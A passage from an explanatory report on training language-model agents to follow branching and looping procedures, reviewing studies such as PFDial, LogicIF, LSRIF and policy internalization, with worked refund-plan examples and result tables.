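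The most likely reason for the wider gaps is that the training plans had no branches. The 8,000 records came from *Facilitating Multi-turn Function Calling for LLMs via Compositional Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which combines simple questions into harder ones in two ways. The first makes one question depend on the answer to another, as in "When was the author of *The Great Gatsby* born?" The second uses two separate lookups to answer a third question, such as what the weather will be when the day's first flight lands in Edinburgh. Neither method adds a condition that would make a plan branch. GPT-4o also wrote each plan from the record of a single run, which shows only the steps taken, not the alternatives. The one training plan that Zeng and colleagues print is also linear.

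This kind of training could teach a model to carry out every line of a plan, since the training prompt said not to skip any. That is correct for a linear plan, but in a branching plan the model has to skip the lines that belong to the other branch. After general training, Qwen3-14B made about 52 more errors with branching plans than with linear ones, and about 31 of these were wrong tool choices. If all 31 came from taking the wrong branch, the model chose wrongly at about a quarter of the roughly 120 branches in the test.

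### Training on flowcharts

Models can learn to choose between branches from training examples that contain them. For *PFDial*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made 12,705 examples in Chinese from 440 flowcharts for work such as customer service and equipment maintenance. Each example gives the model a flowchart as text, the current position and a user's message, and the model must name the next position and write a reply. The researchers then tested models on 80 unfamiliar flowcharts.

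| Model | One possible next step | Two or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 91.9% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 71.3% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 97.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no extra training | 15.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 97.4% | 96.9% |

Part of the improvement came from learning the answer format, because the model had to reproduce the name of the next position exactly. Llama scored 15% on steps with only one possible successor, which is hard to explain otherwise. Each test also covered a single step and supplied the correct current position, so the models never had to track where they were in the flowchart. Even so, the trained models chose well on flowcharts they had never seen, which is better evidence than Zeng and colleagues' results that training can teach models to follow branches in general.

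The researchers also tried adding 440 examples of jumps back to an earlier step, like the refund plan's return to step 1 when no order matches. When they mixed these into the original training, Qwen2.5-7B got 76.3% of 80 backward jumps right and 96.3% of ordinary steps. When they instead trained the model on the jumps after the original training, it got 66.3% of the jumps right and only 76.0% of the ordinary steps. The two methods differ by only eight jumps, but the drop on ordinary steps is far too large to be chance. A company teaching a trained model a new kind of instruction should probably mix in the old examples again.

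### Rewarding correct results

The training described so far had models imitate correct examples. In reinforcement learning, a model makes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Zhang and colleagues built the *LogicIF* test from computer code, and they generated 27,324 training instructions of widely varying difficulty in the same way. They used these to train Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with a reward of 1 if both its answer and its counts of internal steps were right, and 0 otherwise.

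The model made eight attempts at each instruction, and the training compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failed attempt gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that instruction. A training set of only very hard instructions would therefore teach a weak model little.

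The trained model's score rose by 16.7 percentage points on a 102-instruction version of the *LogicIF* test, or about 17 more instructions. On tests that didn't involve following a procedure, it gained 31.4 points on logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), 4.6 on programming (HumanEval), 4.3 on mathematics (MATH-500) and 3.1 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). Zhang and colleagues argue that learning to carry out loops and conditions exactly improves reasoning in general. They may be right, but they didn't train the same model on other kinds of problems with checkable answers, which might have produced similar gains. The training involved no tools, and they left larger models to future work.

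### Rewarding the right branch

Instead of an all-or-nothing reward, Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, give partial credit in a way that takes account of order and branches. They combine the scores for separate requirements by three rules:

- For requirements that apply together, the reward is their average.
- For a condition, only the branch that applies counts.
- For steps in sequence, each failure halves the credit for every later step.

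With m steps, scores a₁ to a_m, and f_j failures before step j, the reward for a sequence is:

reward = (1/m) × Σ 0.5^(f_j) × a_j

For a shortened refund plan, the sequence might be to look up the order, check the date, issue the refund and email a receipt. The refund should be 100% if the package is sealed and 80% if it is open. Suppose the customer has opened the package. The table compares this reward with a plain average over five requirements, which counts the two possible refunds separately.

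| Run | Plain average | Branch-aware reward |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right, 80% refund | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 100% refund, everything else right | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Date check skipped, everything else right | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Receipt forgotten, everything else right | 0.60 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0.5, and dividing by four gives 0.625. The plain average gives the correct refund and the wrong one the same score, so training with it couldn't favour the right branch. The branch-aware reward favours the right branch, but its penalties depend on a step's position, not on how serious the mistake is. If the refund came last, paying the wrong amount would lower the score no more than forgetting the receipt does here.

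Ren and colleagues applied the rules to written answers, not tool calls. The rules typically specified the answer's length, format or style. GPT-4.1 read the input to decide which branch applied, so if it misjudged, training would have rewarded following the wrong branch. The model being trained also had all the facts from the start, whereas a refund agent has to collect them during the run.

The researchers trained six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The most relevant results come from tasks that combine choices with sequences:

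| Model | Two levels: before / after | Three levels: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.7 / 44.3 | 40.0 / 45.9 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.1 / 68.7 | 54.7 / 69.1 |

On *AGENTIF*, which uses the instructions of real agents, the change in score after training ranged from a loss of 0.5 points to a gain of 8.7. Qwen3-8B, which had the highest score before training, gained only 0.6.

To measure the branch rule's effect, the researchers trained Distill-Qwen-7B without it. The model scored 67.9 on IFEval, a test of simple requirements such as word limits, compared with 71.5 with the full method and 61.7 before training. The rule seems to help, but IFEval hardly tests branching, and the paper doesn't report the same comparison for the tasks in the table.

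### Taking the plan out of the prompt

Zeng and colleagues taught a model seven short procedures with only 537 examples, but more complicated rules can take many more. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, wanted to shorten prompts in which a company's rules can take up about 50,000 tokens. They generated artificial rules for five tasks that each required five correct values, and varied how deeply the conditions for each value were nested. After training, the prompt contained only a short code that identified the rules.

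The table shows Qwen3-32B's success rates. The last column gives its results when it also studied practice material before learning from the examples. The researchers had a language model write this material to suit each kind of rule. It included questions about facts and worked cases for complicated conditions.

| Levels of nesting | Rules in the prompt, no training | 1,000 examples | 30,000 examples | 30,000 examples and practice material |
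|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 3% | 78% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 2% | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 1% | 36% | 47% |

Even the best training did not quite match leaving the rules in the prompt. The older Qwen2.5-32B, however, could barely use the rules in its prompt, and training raised its success rate with three levels from 1% to 85%. Each result comes from a single training run.

The low scores are partly due to strict scoring. If errors are independent, a 36% chance of getting all five values right corresponds to about an 82% chance of getting each one right. Zeng and colleagues' 90.2% was for single calls, so the two studies' results are closer than they look.

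The same method succeeded on 28.7% of τ-bench's customer-service tasks, compared with 27.0% for the prompt, and shortened the input by about a third. Those percentages match 33 and 31 successes out of 115 tasks, so the improvement may well be chance. Training on examples alone gave 23.5%, or 27 tasks.

In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put rules about pictures in a model's prompt during training and then removed them. The results were close to random, presumably because the model had learned to read the rules rather than remember them. To fix this, the researchers let the model see the rules for some of its attempts during reinforcement learning, then treated those attempts as if it had answered without the rules.

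### Long runs and changed rules

None of these experiments shows that training keeps an agent on its plan for dozens of steps. Zeng and colleagues removed general training examples with more than eight tool calls, and both their test and the one in *PFDial* scored one step at a time. *LogicIF* and *LSRIF* trained models to write a single answer. Training might reduce the decline in accuracy over a long run, or it might only raise accuracy at the start.

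More evidence exists about what happens when a procedure changes, and it is discouraging. Liu and colleagues used the prompt to replace either all or some of the rules their trained Qwen3-32B had learned. They used the rules with three levels of nesting, on which the untrained model had succeeded 53% of the time.

| Training | All rules replaced | Some rules replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 examples | 0% | 0% |
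| 30,000 examples and practice material | 5% | 25% |

The problem was specific to the tasks the model had learned. Its general ability to follow instructions held up, with an IFEval score that stayed at about 44%. Coding agents have a similar problem with plans that go against their habits, but here the researchers created the habit themselves. None of the studies of general training tested whether such training makes a model more likely to follow a plan that contradicts what it would normally do.

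If the shop trained a model on its 30-day refund period and later shortened the period to 14 days, the model might keep paying refunds under the old rule, even with the new one in its prompt. The shop would have to test the model on orders between 15 and 30 days old before relying on it, and would probably have to retrain it. If the shop's rules change often, general training is safer, provided the examples include branches.
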